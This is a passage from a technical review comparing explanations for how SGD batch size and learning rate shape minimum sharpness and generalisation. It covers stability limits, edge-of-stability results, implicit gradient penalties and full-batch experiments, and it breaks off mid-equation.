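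The two studies also differed in tuning and regularisation. Smith, Elsen and De tuned the learning rate but kept the momentum, the shape of the schedule and the penalty on large weights the same for all batch sizes. Shallue's group tuned momentum and, for some networks, the schedule, and added label smoothing where large batches overfitted. Better settings might close the gap at B = 16,384. Smith, Elsen and De limit their conclusions to the schedule and networks they used.

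A decisive experiment would train one network at batch sizes from a few hundred up to the whole training set, with ghost batch normalisation throughout. It would tune the learning rate, momentum, schedule and regularisation with equal effort at each batch size, try many training lengths, and compare the best test accuracies. It would then repeat the large-batch runs with added noise that matches the covariance of small-batch noise, as Hoffer's random multipliers do. If large batches matched small ones through tuning and longer training alone, with no more regularisation than the small batches needed, too few steps and poor tuning would explain the gap. If they caught up only with the added noise, the lack of noise would explain it. If they needed extra regularisation instead, as in full-batch training with added penalties, noise would be useful, but other regularisation could replace it.

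## The view that stability limits set the sharpness

Smith, Elsen and De treat curvature as a limit on the learning rate, because training diverges when η exceeds 2/λ_max. The same inequality means that, at a given η, SGD cannot stay in a minimum that is too sharp, so the learning rate and batch size restrict where training can end. This explanation of flat minima does not require the equilibrium distribution that the ratio theory assumes.

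### Why gradient descent leaves a sharp bowl

In a one-weight bowl of curvature a, a noiseless step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the distance grows once a exceeds 2/η. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20. Starting at a distance of 1, fifty steps lead to very different results on either side of it:

- a = 19: the factor is −0.9 and the final distance is 0.005.
- a = 21: the factor is −1.1 and the final distance is 117.

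In both cases the weight jumps across the bowl at every step, but the jumps shrink in one and grow in the other.

### Stability under batch noise

SGD has a stricter stability limit than gradient descent because each step uses the loss on a different batch. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) illustrates this with one weight x and two training examples. The average loss has minima at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0 both examples have curvature 2, while at x = 1 one has curvature 0.2 and the other 3.8. The average curvature is 2 at both minima, so gradient descent with η = 0.7 is stable at either.

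With B = 1, however, SGD near x = 1 multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.86 when it draws the first example and by −1.66 when it draws the second. The mean squared distance therefore grows by 75% per step, and the weight escapes. Near x = 0, the factor is −0.4 for both examples, so the weight stays near that minimum.

For the general one-weight condition, suppose the network fits every example, so that all their losses have a minimum at x = 0. Let the curvatures have mean a and standard deviation s across examples. A batch then has an average curvature a_B with mean a and variance of about s²/B. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa_B, and the mean of x² by

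E(1 − ηa_B)² = (1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B.

The minimum is stable if this is at most 1. Expanding the square and dividing by η²a gives an equivalent condition:

a + s²/(aB) ≤ 2/η.

The first term alone gives the limit for gradient descent, and the second is the effect of batch noise. When ηa is small, the first term is negligible next to 2/η, and the condition becomes

s²/a ≤ 2B/η.

The ratio of learning rate to batch size therefore reappears without any assumption that training reaches equilibrium. In the ratio theory, noise keeps the weights moving even at the minimum, whereas in this model every example has zero gradient there, so the noise is proportional to the distance from the minimum.

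Wu and colleagues simplify the condition to two separate limits, a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η, and conclude that learning rate and batch size play different roles. Raising η tightens both limits, while reducing B tightens only the limit on s. To explain why small batches also lead to lower sharpness, they rely on the observation that s was roughly proportional to a across many trained networks, a relationship their theory does not predict.

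They tested the limit on sharpness by training two networks with full-batch gradient descent and squared error, using 1,000 images for each. The CIFAR-10 images came from two classes.

| η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
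| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Gradient descent ended almost exactly at the limit in every run except one at the lowest learning rate. With SGD on the CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, the spread s fell from about 350 for the full batch to about 100 at B = 4, half the limit of 200.

In another experiment, they started SGD from minima that gradient descent had found at η = 0.1, and kept the same learning rate. SGD escaped from a minimum with a sharpness of 19.7 and a spread of 45.2 when the batch size was 1 or 4, for which the limits on the spread are 10 and 20. It did not escape from a second minimum, with a sharpness of 19.9 and a spread of 51.7, when the batch size was 100, as the limit of 100 predicts. But the combined condition gives about 21 for this minimum, just above 2/η = 20, and so predicts an escape. A possible reason is that, in a large network, the spread s is the largest in any direction,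 and the spread along the steepest direction may have been smaller.

### Many steep directions

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact limit for any number of weights. A stable minimum must satisfy the one-weight condition along its steepest direction, but satisfying it does not guarantee stability. They also found that SGD has the same stability limit as an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise. At B = 32, about one step in 32 of that algorithm would be noisy. Moderate batches therefore have nearly the same limit as the full batch, unless curvature varies greatly between examples. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) also reports that the difference between the two limits is often very small at practical batch sizes.

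If the stability limit hardly changes between B = 256 and B = 5,000, stability alone cannot explain why Keskar's large-batch minima were 9 to 220 times sharper. The comparison is imperfect because Keskar used Adam, which has a different stability limit from plain SGD.

At very small batch sizes, many directions contribute to the instability together. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives that at B = 1 the whole trace of the Hessian must be at most 2/η, whereas full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, extend this to other batch sizes for squared error. They measure the effect of noise by

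K ≈ (η/B) Σ λᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ),

and SGD becomes unstable when K reaches 1. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a step on one example changes the outputs on the others. Where the network fits the data exactly, they equal the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. At B = 10, ten directions with a curvature of 1/η, half the full-batch limit, are enough to bring K to 1.

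If all the curvatures are well below 2/η, K is approximately (η/2B) Tr(H), so stability requires

Tr(H) ≤ 2B/η.

This limit contains the same ratio and trace as the loss formula of Jastrzębski and colleagues, but it restricts the minima where SGD can stay. It is tighter than the limit on the largest eigenvalue when B is below about Tr(H)/λ_max, which is roughly the number of steep directions. In experiments on neural networks, Agarwala and Pennington found that K settled near 1 and, at small batch sizes, varied slowly with η/B.

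### How sharpness changes during training

A stability limit is only an upper bound on sharpness, so it does not explain why gradient descent ended so close to the limit in Wu's experiments when flatter minima were available. Wu's group suggested that sharp minima might be more common. A better explanation came from later measurements during training, which showed that sharpness tends to rise until instability stops it.

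Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues of two CIFAR-10 networks. The eigenvalues grew quickly in the first epochs, peaked and then declined. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch made the peak lower and earlier.

They also examined the part of each step that lies along the steepest direction. In a small convolutional network, taking only this part and doubling it raised the loss by 2.1% on average, while halving it lowered the loss by about 2%, so the usual steps were already close to overshooting. When they removed this part from every step of training, the network reached a similar loss in a sharper region, so movement along the steepest direction does little to reduce the loss but keeps the sharpness down.

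In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) applied Wu's condition to early training. In their model, the curvature along the steepest direction increases until the condition becomes an equality. They call this the break-even point, after which the curvature cannot rise further. With B = 128, the sharpness of a small convolutional network peaked at 26.27 for η = 0.1 and at 211.17 for η = 0.01. The peaks came early, when training accuracy was near 60%. Both are slightly above the full-batch limits of 2/η (20 and 200), so batch noise cannot have lowered the limit by much.

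Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that the gradient covariance C depends on the learning rate and batch size, so the three factors are not independent. They trained one network with batches of 10 and another with batches of 100, then measured the gradient variance of both using batches of 128. The variance peaked at 5.56 for the first network and 10.86 for the second.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness in full-batch training rises steadily until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. They call the rise progressive sharpening and the later phase the edge of stability. They stress that this exact rule applies only to full-batch training. The cause of progressive sharpening is less clear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that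 earlier work assumed progressive sharpening without explaining its mechanism.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) used a mechanism they call self-stabilisation to explain why training at the edge does not diverge. When the weights oscillate along the steepest direction, a displacement x adds ½λ_max x² to the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving the other weights to where λ_max is lower. Larger oscillations therefore push the network more strongly towards flatter regions, and the oscillations die down once λ_max falls below 2/η.

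### Batch sharpness

With SGD, the sharpness of the full training loss usually stops rising at a lower value that depends on batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η in this case too. They found one in the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient:

batch sharpness = E(g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / E(‖g_B‖²),

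where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch, and E is an average over batches. For the full batch, this is the curvature along the gradient.

The value 2/η follows from the effect of one step on the batch that produced it. If the batch's loss is quadratic, the step changes it by

−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B.

The average change is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that, a typical step raises the loss on its own batch.

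Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Across a range of learning rates η and batch sizes, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. The largest eigenvalue λ_max stopped rising at the same time but at a lower value, which decreased with batch size.

A quantity can level off near 2/η without instability being the cause, because SGD with a constant learning rate jitters even in a flat, stable bowl, and some measures of that jitter also equal 2/η. Changing the learning rate or batch size during training can tell the two cases apart. In a stable bowl, a higher learning rate or smaller batch only makes the jitter larger. In experiments where batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, these changes instead made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled at the new limit. The same changes earlier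 in training caused no such spike.

The full-batch limit cannot explain the spike after the batch-size change, because changing B has no immediate effect on the full training loss or its Hessian, and λ_max was already below 2/η. Lowering η or increasing B allowed sharpness to rise again. But after a cut in the learning rate, λ_max settled lower than it would have if the whole run had used the lower rate. The final sharpness therefore also depends on earlier learning rates, which matters for ordinary training with learning rate decay.

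Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that, on a quadratic loss, SGD is unstable when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a certain margin. Some margin is necessary. In Wu's two-example problem, batch sharpness near x = 1 is 3.79, and SGD is stable there exactly when 2/η is at least 3.62. At η = 0.54, 2/η is 3.70, so batch sharpness is above 2/η but the mean squared distance still shrinks.

Momentum makes the limit much more sensitive to batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η for small batches and 2(1 + m)/η for large ones, where m is the momentum. At η = 0.004 and m = 0.9, these values are 50 and 950. Their one-weight condition,

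a/(1 + m) + s²/(aB(1 − m)) ≤ 2/η,

shows why: momentum relaxes the limit from average curvature but tightens the limit from noise. On 8,000 images, batches of up to 16 counted as small, and the transition to large-batch behaviour was gradual. Andreyev and colleagues place much of ordinary CIFAR-10 training in this transition. With momentum, then, stability could explain larger differences between practical batch sizes than the results for plain SGD suggest.

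### How far full-batch sharpness falls below the limit

The batch sharpness result does not predict λ_max, the quantity in most of the flat-minimum literature. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis derive a formula for it by adding gradient noise to Damian's account. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the difference between λ_max and 2/η. The process has four stages:

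1. Progressive sharpening: while x is small, each step raises y by ηα on average, where α is the rate at which sharpness increases in the downhill direction.
2. Growing oscillation: each step takes x to −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ, where ζ is the gradient noise along the steepest direction. If y is positive, the oscillation grows.
3. Self-stabilisation: the oscillation lowers y by ηβx²/2 per step. The strength β is the squared length of the gradient of λ_max, leaving out its component along the steepest direction.
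4. Balance with the noise: at each step the noise adds η²σ² to the mean of x², where σ² is the variance of ζ. The oscillation can only stay the same size if it would otherwise shrink, so y must be negative.

Sharpening and self-stabilisation balance when E(x²) = 2α/β. For this average to stay constant despite the noise, −2ηy E(x²) must equal η²σ². Solving for y gives

λ_max ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

The derivation treats α, β and σ² as constant and assumes that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, the gap below 2/η is proportional to η/B if nothing else changes.

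Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. At η = 0.01, their small fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with the full batch, slightly above 2/η = 200, so they measured the gap from the full-batch value instead of from 2/η. The gap was proportional to B^−1.27 and the noise variance to B^−1.21, with both exponents close to the predicted −1. Small batches lowered sharpness more in a convolutional network, from about 202 with the full batch to 131 with batches of 50.

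With constant α and β, the formula predicts that raising the learning rate η from 0.005 to 0.02 at B = 200 would make the gap four times as large, but the gap shrank from 4.27 to 2.29. Liao and colleagues attribute this to changes in α and β. That is possible, but it means the formula alone cannot predict how the gap varies with η. They also could not check the gap's absolute size against the formula, because α often came out negative when they measured it at the oscillating weights. At B = 100, batch sharpness was only about 183, some 8% below the value where it should settle.

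Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law for the gap between λ_max and 2/η as batch size changed. The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. If λ_max settles slightly above 2/η in full-batch training, the gap measured from 2/η reaches zero at some finite batch size, which no power law can do.

They also tried to reproduce the effect of small batches by adding Gaussian noise to full-batch training. λ_max did not fall with isotropic noise or with noise that had only the diagonal of SGD's covariance, but it did fall when the training examples were randomly weighted. They conclude that the variation in curvature between batches is essential, whereas Liao's mechanism needs only gradient noise along the steepest direction. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because both kinds of Gaussian noise would put little of their variance along that direction. It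 still complicates the interpretation of Hoffer's random multipliers, which vary both the gradient and the curvature from step to step.

Small batches may also slow progressive sharpening. Agarwala and Pennington call this conservative sharpening. In a simplified model, they find that SGD noise suppresses the growth of large eigenvalues more than that of small ones. A small-batch run could therefore have low sharpness because it has not yet reached its stability limit.

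Whether the stability limit sets the sharpness also depends on the loss function. When Liao and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with the log loss, sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105, well below 200, and then fell to between 14 and 18 at every batch size. As the network becomes confident in the correct labels, the curvature of the log loss approaches zero, so the limit has no effect late in training. The limit could still affect the path of early training, which is when the break-even experiments found it.

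### Doubling the learning rate and batch size together

The ratio theory and the stability view make different predictions when η and B both double. In the ratio theory, the two runs simulate the same SDE, so their sharpness should be the same. In Liao's formula, the gap stays the same if α and β don't change, but 2/η halves, so a network near the limit should end up about half as sharp.

The one-weight condition shows how the prediction changes with batch size. If s = κa for some constant κ, as Wu's group roughly found, the highest stable curvature is

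a = (2/η) / (1 + κ²/B).

When B is much larger than κ², this limit is close to 2/η and depends only on the learning rate. When B is much smaller than κ², it is close to 2B/(κ²η) and depends only on the ratio B/η. One of Wu's Fashion-MNIST minima had a spread 2.3 times its sharpness, so κ² is about 5. The table uses this value and doubles both η and B, starting from η = 0.01.

| B before doubling | Limit before doubling | Limit after doubling | Change |
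|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 29 | −14% |
| 4 | 89 | 62 | −31% |
| 32 | 173 | 93 | −46% |
| 128 | 192 | 98 | −49% |

The ratio theory predicts no change in any row. The stability view predicts almost no change at the smallest batch sizes, but a fall of almost half at ordinary ones. The batch size at which its prediction shifts varies between networks. To match the sharpness of 131 in Liao's convolutional network at B = 50, κ² would have to be about 27. The break-even model of Jastrzębski and colleagues assumes that gradient variance along the steepest direction is proportional to curvature. Its limit therefore halves at every batch size, if the weights are equally far from the minimum.

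Liao's experiments allow an approximate test, although they were not designed for it. The fully connected network had a sharpness of about 200 at η = 0.01 and B = 100. At η = 0.02 and B = 200, the full-batch limit is 100 and the measured sharpness was only 2.29 below the full-batch value, so the sharpness must have been roughly 100. The ratio η/B is the same in both cases, but the sharpness differs by a factor of about two, which agrees with the stability view and contradicts the ratio theory.

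Two other results support this view. Mulayoff and Michaeli found on MNIST that the curves of sharpness against learning rate were nearly the same for all batch sizes of 32 and above. In that range, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size would therefore have almost the same effect on sharpness as doubling the learning rate alone. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* comes closest to a direct test. In its runs with a fixed ratio of learning rate to batch size, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell as the learning rate rose.

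The evidence against this view is weaker. Equal ratios gave equally wide minima in the VGG-11 interpolation plots, but those plots might not reveal a difference in the largest eigenvalue. In each of Luo and Wang's two pairs of runs with equal ratios, the run with the larger η and B had the higher Hessian trace, which neither theory predicts. But the learning rate fell by a factor of a hundred during those runs, which raised the stability limit by the same factor, so the limit may no longer have constrained the sharpness at the end.

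## The view that noise acts as a hidden penalty on the loss

A stability limit rules out minima that are too sharp for a given learning rate and batch size, but many others remain. The fourth view is that SGD favours some of these because it behaves as if it were minimising the training loss plus an extra term. Unlike weight decay, which practitioners add deliberately, this term arises from the size of the steps and the differences between batches, so researchers call its effect implicit regularisation.

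### The penalty from finite steps

Gradient flow is the path the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Gradient descent leaves this path because it holds the gradient g fixed for the whole of each step. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

−ηg + ½η²Hg + smaller terms,

where the term in Hg comes from the change in the gradient along the way. A step of gradient descent moves them by −ηg alone, so it differs from the flow by about −½η²Hg.

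Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found a modified loss whose gradient flow does match the steps. Hg is the gradient of ½‖g‖², so adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss adds (η/2)Hg to its gradient. Over a time η, this moves the weights by the missing −½η²Hg. Up to smaller terms, gradient descent on L therefore follows gradient flow on

L + (η/4)‖g‖².

In the one-weight bowl with h = 2 and η = 0.1, a step multiplies the weight by 0.8. Gradient flow on the original loss multiplies it by 0.819, and gradient flow on the modified loss by 0.803.

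The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin point out that every minimum of L therefore remains a minimum of the modified loss, and that the penalty does not help the weights escape from one. The penalty does change the path the weights take, which matters in large networks because many different settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly.

### The term that depends on batch size

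In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to batches. They assumed that each epoch uses every example exactly once, as most training code does, whereas the SDE is derived for independent draws.

By the time SGD reaches batch j, the earlier batches have moved the weights and so changed batch j's gradient. To second order, this adds η²H_j g_k to the epoch's total movement for every batch k that came before j. Averaged over all orders, each pair of different batches contributes half of that. Gradient flow over the same time has the same contributions, plus one for each batch paired with itself. The modified loss must cancel these extra terms, which gives

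L + (η/4) × (average of ‖g_B‖² over the batches).

A batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise. If N is much larger than B, the modified loss is therefore on average

L + (η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4B) Tr(C).

The last term penalises parameter values where the gradient varies between examples. It usually outweighs the middle term when batches are small, so runs with the same ratio η/B have nearly the same penalty. With very large batches the middle term dominates, and it depends on η but not on B.

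The last term is the same expression as Wang's average loss in a single bowl with constant noise. Here C changes from place to place, so the term has a gradient that can push the weights from one region to another. Jastrzębski and colleagues' loss formula lacked this mechanism.

The derivation has a serious weakness, which Smith, Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. It neglects higher powers of ηN/B, the SDE time in one epoch, even though this number is often large. It is about 24 for 50,000 images, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, the best rate in one of their experiments. The series also fails close to the stability limit, where the weights oscillate.

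### A worked example with two weights

Barrett and Dherin illustrate the penalty with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly. The sharpness on this curve is a² + b², which has its minimum value of 2 at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1.

Let r = 1 − ab be the error. A step changes a to a + ηrb and b to b + ηra. Squaring and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the weights:

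new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

Gradient flow, the limit of tiny steps, leaves the imbalance unchanged. Finite steps reduce it, which leads to flatter solutions. The table starts from a = 4 and b = 2, where the imbalance is 12.

| Method | Final imbalance | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.05 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

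The imbalance stops shrinking once the error reaches zero, so gradient descent stops well short of the flattest solution.

Random labels remove this obstacle. Suppose every example in every batch has a fresh label, equal to 1 plus noise of variance σ². The error then never settles at zero, and the imbalance keeps shrinking by a factor of about 1 − η²σ²/B per step. The weights move along the curve until a and b are equal. Each step covers η units of SDE time, so the rate per unit of time is ησ²/B, which is proportional to η/B. The penalty (η/4B) Tr(C) gives exactly this rate, since Tr(C) = σ²(a² + b²) on the curve.

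### Label noise and the choice between perfect fits

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) derives this effect for networks of any design trained with squared error and fresh label noise at each step. Near a perfect fit, SGD behaves as if it had a penalty on the squared gradient of the network's output, summed over the training examples. This is because the gradient of each example's loss at a perfect fit is its label noise times the gradient of the output. With squared error, the average squared output gradient at a perfect fit is also the trace of the Hessian. Label noise therefore penalises the same measure of width that Jastrzębski and colleagues use in their theory.

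In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty's predictions in linear networks that learn to reproduce their input from noisy labels. In the smallest case, which has two weights like the example above, SGD quickly reached the curve of perfect solutions and then drifted slowly to one of the two flattest points. With two weight matrices, the perfect solutions are the infinitely many pairs whose product is the identity matrix. The penalty predicts that the first layer stretches its input by the fourth root of the noise variance in each direction, so 16 times the variance gives twice the stretch. The trained networks closely matched the predictions.

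This is good evidence that the penalty affects which solution SGD reaches, but not that this improves generalisation, because all the solutions compute the same function. Arditi and colleagues also drew new examples at every step, which the derivation by Smith, Dherin and colleagues does not cover, and did not prove that SGD must reach the solutions with the lowest penalty.

The choice does affect generalisation in a diagonal linear network, which predicts Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ and so gives input i the coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. For a given βᵢ, the smallest possible value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² is 2|βᵢ|. If all inputs have the same average square, label noise therefore acts like a penalty on Σ|βᵢ|. Statisticians use this penalty, the lasso, to set many coefficients to zero, which helps when only a few inputs matter. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) credits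 HaoChen and colleagues with the general point that noise whose strength depends on the weights steers SGD towards solutions that generalise well.

Large steps cannot always replace the noise in diagonal linear networks. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that, when few inputs matter, large learning rates improve the solutions of SGD but harm those of full-batch gradient descent.

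Fresh label noise is artificial, however. Ordinary training labels are fixed, so the gradient noise disappears as the network comes to fit every example, and the drift stops too.

### Tests on image networks

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST and compared them at the point in training when each reached its highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients, were more accurate and tolerated random changes to their weights better. These results fit the penalty, but also fit most other explanations of why large learning rates help. Barrett and Dherin then added the squared gradient norm to the loss explicitly, which raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 points. A well-tuned ResNet-18 reaches over 95%, so the baseline must have been weak.

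Smith, Dherin and colleagues ran a more specific test on a small wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at B = 32 with a constant learning rate and no batch normalisation. With the ordinary loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 1/64. They then fixed the learning rate at 1/512, where the implicit penalty is weak, and added the penalty explicitly with strength λ in place of η. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 1/64, the same as the best learning rate. With the ordinary loss, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy, but with the explicit penalty the two were equal. When they varied the batch size, accuracy depended on λ/B, just as it depends on η/B in ordinary training.

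This agreement is surprisingly good for a theory that assumes ηN/B is small, and it is the best evidence that the penalty explains much of the benefit of large learning rates. But it comes from one small network, and the learning rates tested were powers of two, so the match between the best values is approximate.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues also tested whether the penalty or the SDE better explains SGD's test accuracy. They took n consecutive steps on each batch, with a learning rate of η/n, before drawing the next batch. To first order this simulates the same SDE as ordinary SGD, but the penalty is n times weaker. On a 16-layer wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16. The n = 16 run made 16 times as many updates, so too few updates cannot be the reason for the drop.

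The result is a problem for the ratio theory, in which only the SDE matters, but it does not distinguish the penalty view from the stability view. With more steps per batch, training became unstable at a lower learning rate per step. Smith, Dherin and colleagues argue that this limits the penalty, but a lower learning rate per step also permits sharper minima.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out a direct test of the penalty that compares a full-batch step with exact gradient flow over the same time. It notes that comparing the step with −ηg would always give a difference of zero, and that approximating the flow with smaller steps would introduce the same kind of error that the test is meant to measure. The test concerns the coefficient η/4, not whether the penalty helps generalisation.

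### Why the shape of the noise matters

The finite-step penalty cannot move the weights out of a minimum, but noise can, and its direction affects how quickly. Suppose that the weights start at the bottom of a bowl. In a direction with curvature λ and gradient variance c, their average squared displacement after a short time t is (η/B)ct. Adding up the directions, the loss rises by about

(ηt/2B) Tr(HC).

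*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses Tr(HC) to compare kinds of noise with the same total variance. For example, suppose one direction has curvature 100, 99 others have curvature 1, and the total variance is 100. Isotropic noise gives Tr(HC) = 199. If the variance is proportional to the curvature, Tr(HC) is about 5,075, so the loss rises about 25 times as fast. This effect doesn't require C to equal H, as long as the noise is strongest in the directions of highest curvature.

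This measure describes how fast the weights start to climb, not how likely they are to leave the minimum. In an exactly quadratic bowl with constant noise, the average loss eventually levels off at Wang's value of (η/4B) Tr(C), however the noise is spread across directions. The loss reaches that level sooner when the noise lies along steep directions. Whether the weights escape also depends on the barriers around the minimum.

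The paper's main experiment therefore tested escape directly. A small convolutional network first trained by full-batch gradient descent on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of them with random labels. After 3,000 steps it fit all the labels. Training then continued with different kinds of noise. SGD with B = 20 moved to a flatter region with better test accuracy, and so did full-batch training with Gaussian noise along the main directions of C or H, or along the steepest direction alone. Isotropic noise did not produce this move, either at the same total strength as SGD's noise or at the best strength found by a search, and neither did noise with only the diagonal of SGD's covariance. Isotropic and diagonal noise also did worse than SGD for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

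Andreyev and Beneventano also found that isotropic and diagonal noise did not lower sharpness, but they attributed the effect of batches to varying curvature. Here, Gaussian noise along the steepest direction was enough to lower sharpness. This supports the simpler explanation that varying curvature isn't necessary, at least for a small network that starts in a sharp minimum.

### Replacing the noise with an explicit penalty

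If SGD owes its advantage to a hidden penalty, full-batch training with the same penalty should do as well. Geiping and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their SGD baseline used a batch size of 128, momentum, and random image flips and crops. In full-batch training, they applied batch normalisation to fixed blocks of 128 images so that it added no randomness. The table shows the accuracy after each added change.

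| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, B = 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| + longer training, new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty on blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| + doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| + penalty on blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 95.68% |

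The new schedule raised the learning rate to 0.4 over 400 steps and then lowered it to 0.1. Gradient clipping shortened any full gradient longer than 0.25, which kept the run stable when the loss spiked. The penalty was η/4 times the average squared gradient of the blocks, as in the modified loss for SGD. Geiping and colleagues estimated the penalty's gradient from the difference between two nearby gradients, because computing it exactly was too slow.

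Longer training and clipping closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point accuracy gap between full-batch training and SGD. They also brought the training loss close to that of SGD, so most of the original gap was a failure to optimise. Only the last two points required the penalty and the higher learning rate that it made useful. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%.

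The full-batch runs matched SGD with 1/39 as many updates, although they made ten times as many passes through the data. Large batches therefore do not always need as many steps as small ones, although Hoffer's remedy might suggest that they do.

Two comparisons suggest that the penalty gives full-batch training an effect SGD already has. Adding the penalty to SGD raised accuracy by only 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs. Other changes to full-batch training, including label smoothing, did not help significantly. The recipe matched or beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and came within about half a point of it on VGG-16.

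The random flips and crops were still a source of gradient noise, so Geiping and colleagues also trained without them. Full-batch training then reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with double the learning rate. When they trained on ten fixed, altered copies of every image, the full batch reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. This full-batch run involved no randomness after the initial weights were set.

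Noise is therefore not necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the penalty can replace it. It is still useful, since full-batch training without the penalty remained almost two points behind SGD. The penalty relies on the gradients of separate blocks, so it uses the same information about how gradients differ between examples that small batches provide through noise. SGD gets the benefit with much less computation. The experiment covers only one small dataset, and it does not prove that SGD works through this penalty, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

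Other penalties may serve the same purpose. The trace of the Fisher matrix, for example, is close to Tr(C) when the network's predictions match the real labels and the full gradient is small. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) penalises this trace and links its value early in training to generalisation. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) compares several candidate penalties. The penalised quantities tend to rise and fall together in ordinary training, so only penalising them separately can show which of them is important.

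### Which features the network learns

Noise and large steps might also change which patterns a network learns, which is a different effect from leading it to a flat minimum. Barrett and Dherin cite Li, Wei and Ma (2019), who found that networks tended to memorise with small learning rates and generalised better with large ones. Barrett and Dherin suggest that their own penalty matters most at the start of training, when it can direct the weights towards flatter regions.

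*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023): with a large learning rate, the loss can stop falling for a time while the gradient and the noise together push the network towards sparser solutions. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues add that, according to such experiments, large steps without noise may not be enough to have this effect.

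Corlouer and colleagues' own results show a smaller role for noise. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn, as they learned to match a target matrix. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the target's components one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. In a two-layer network without noise, the learned strength w of a component with true strength s follows

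dw/dt = 2(s − w)w,

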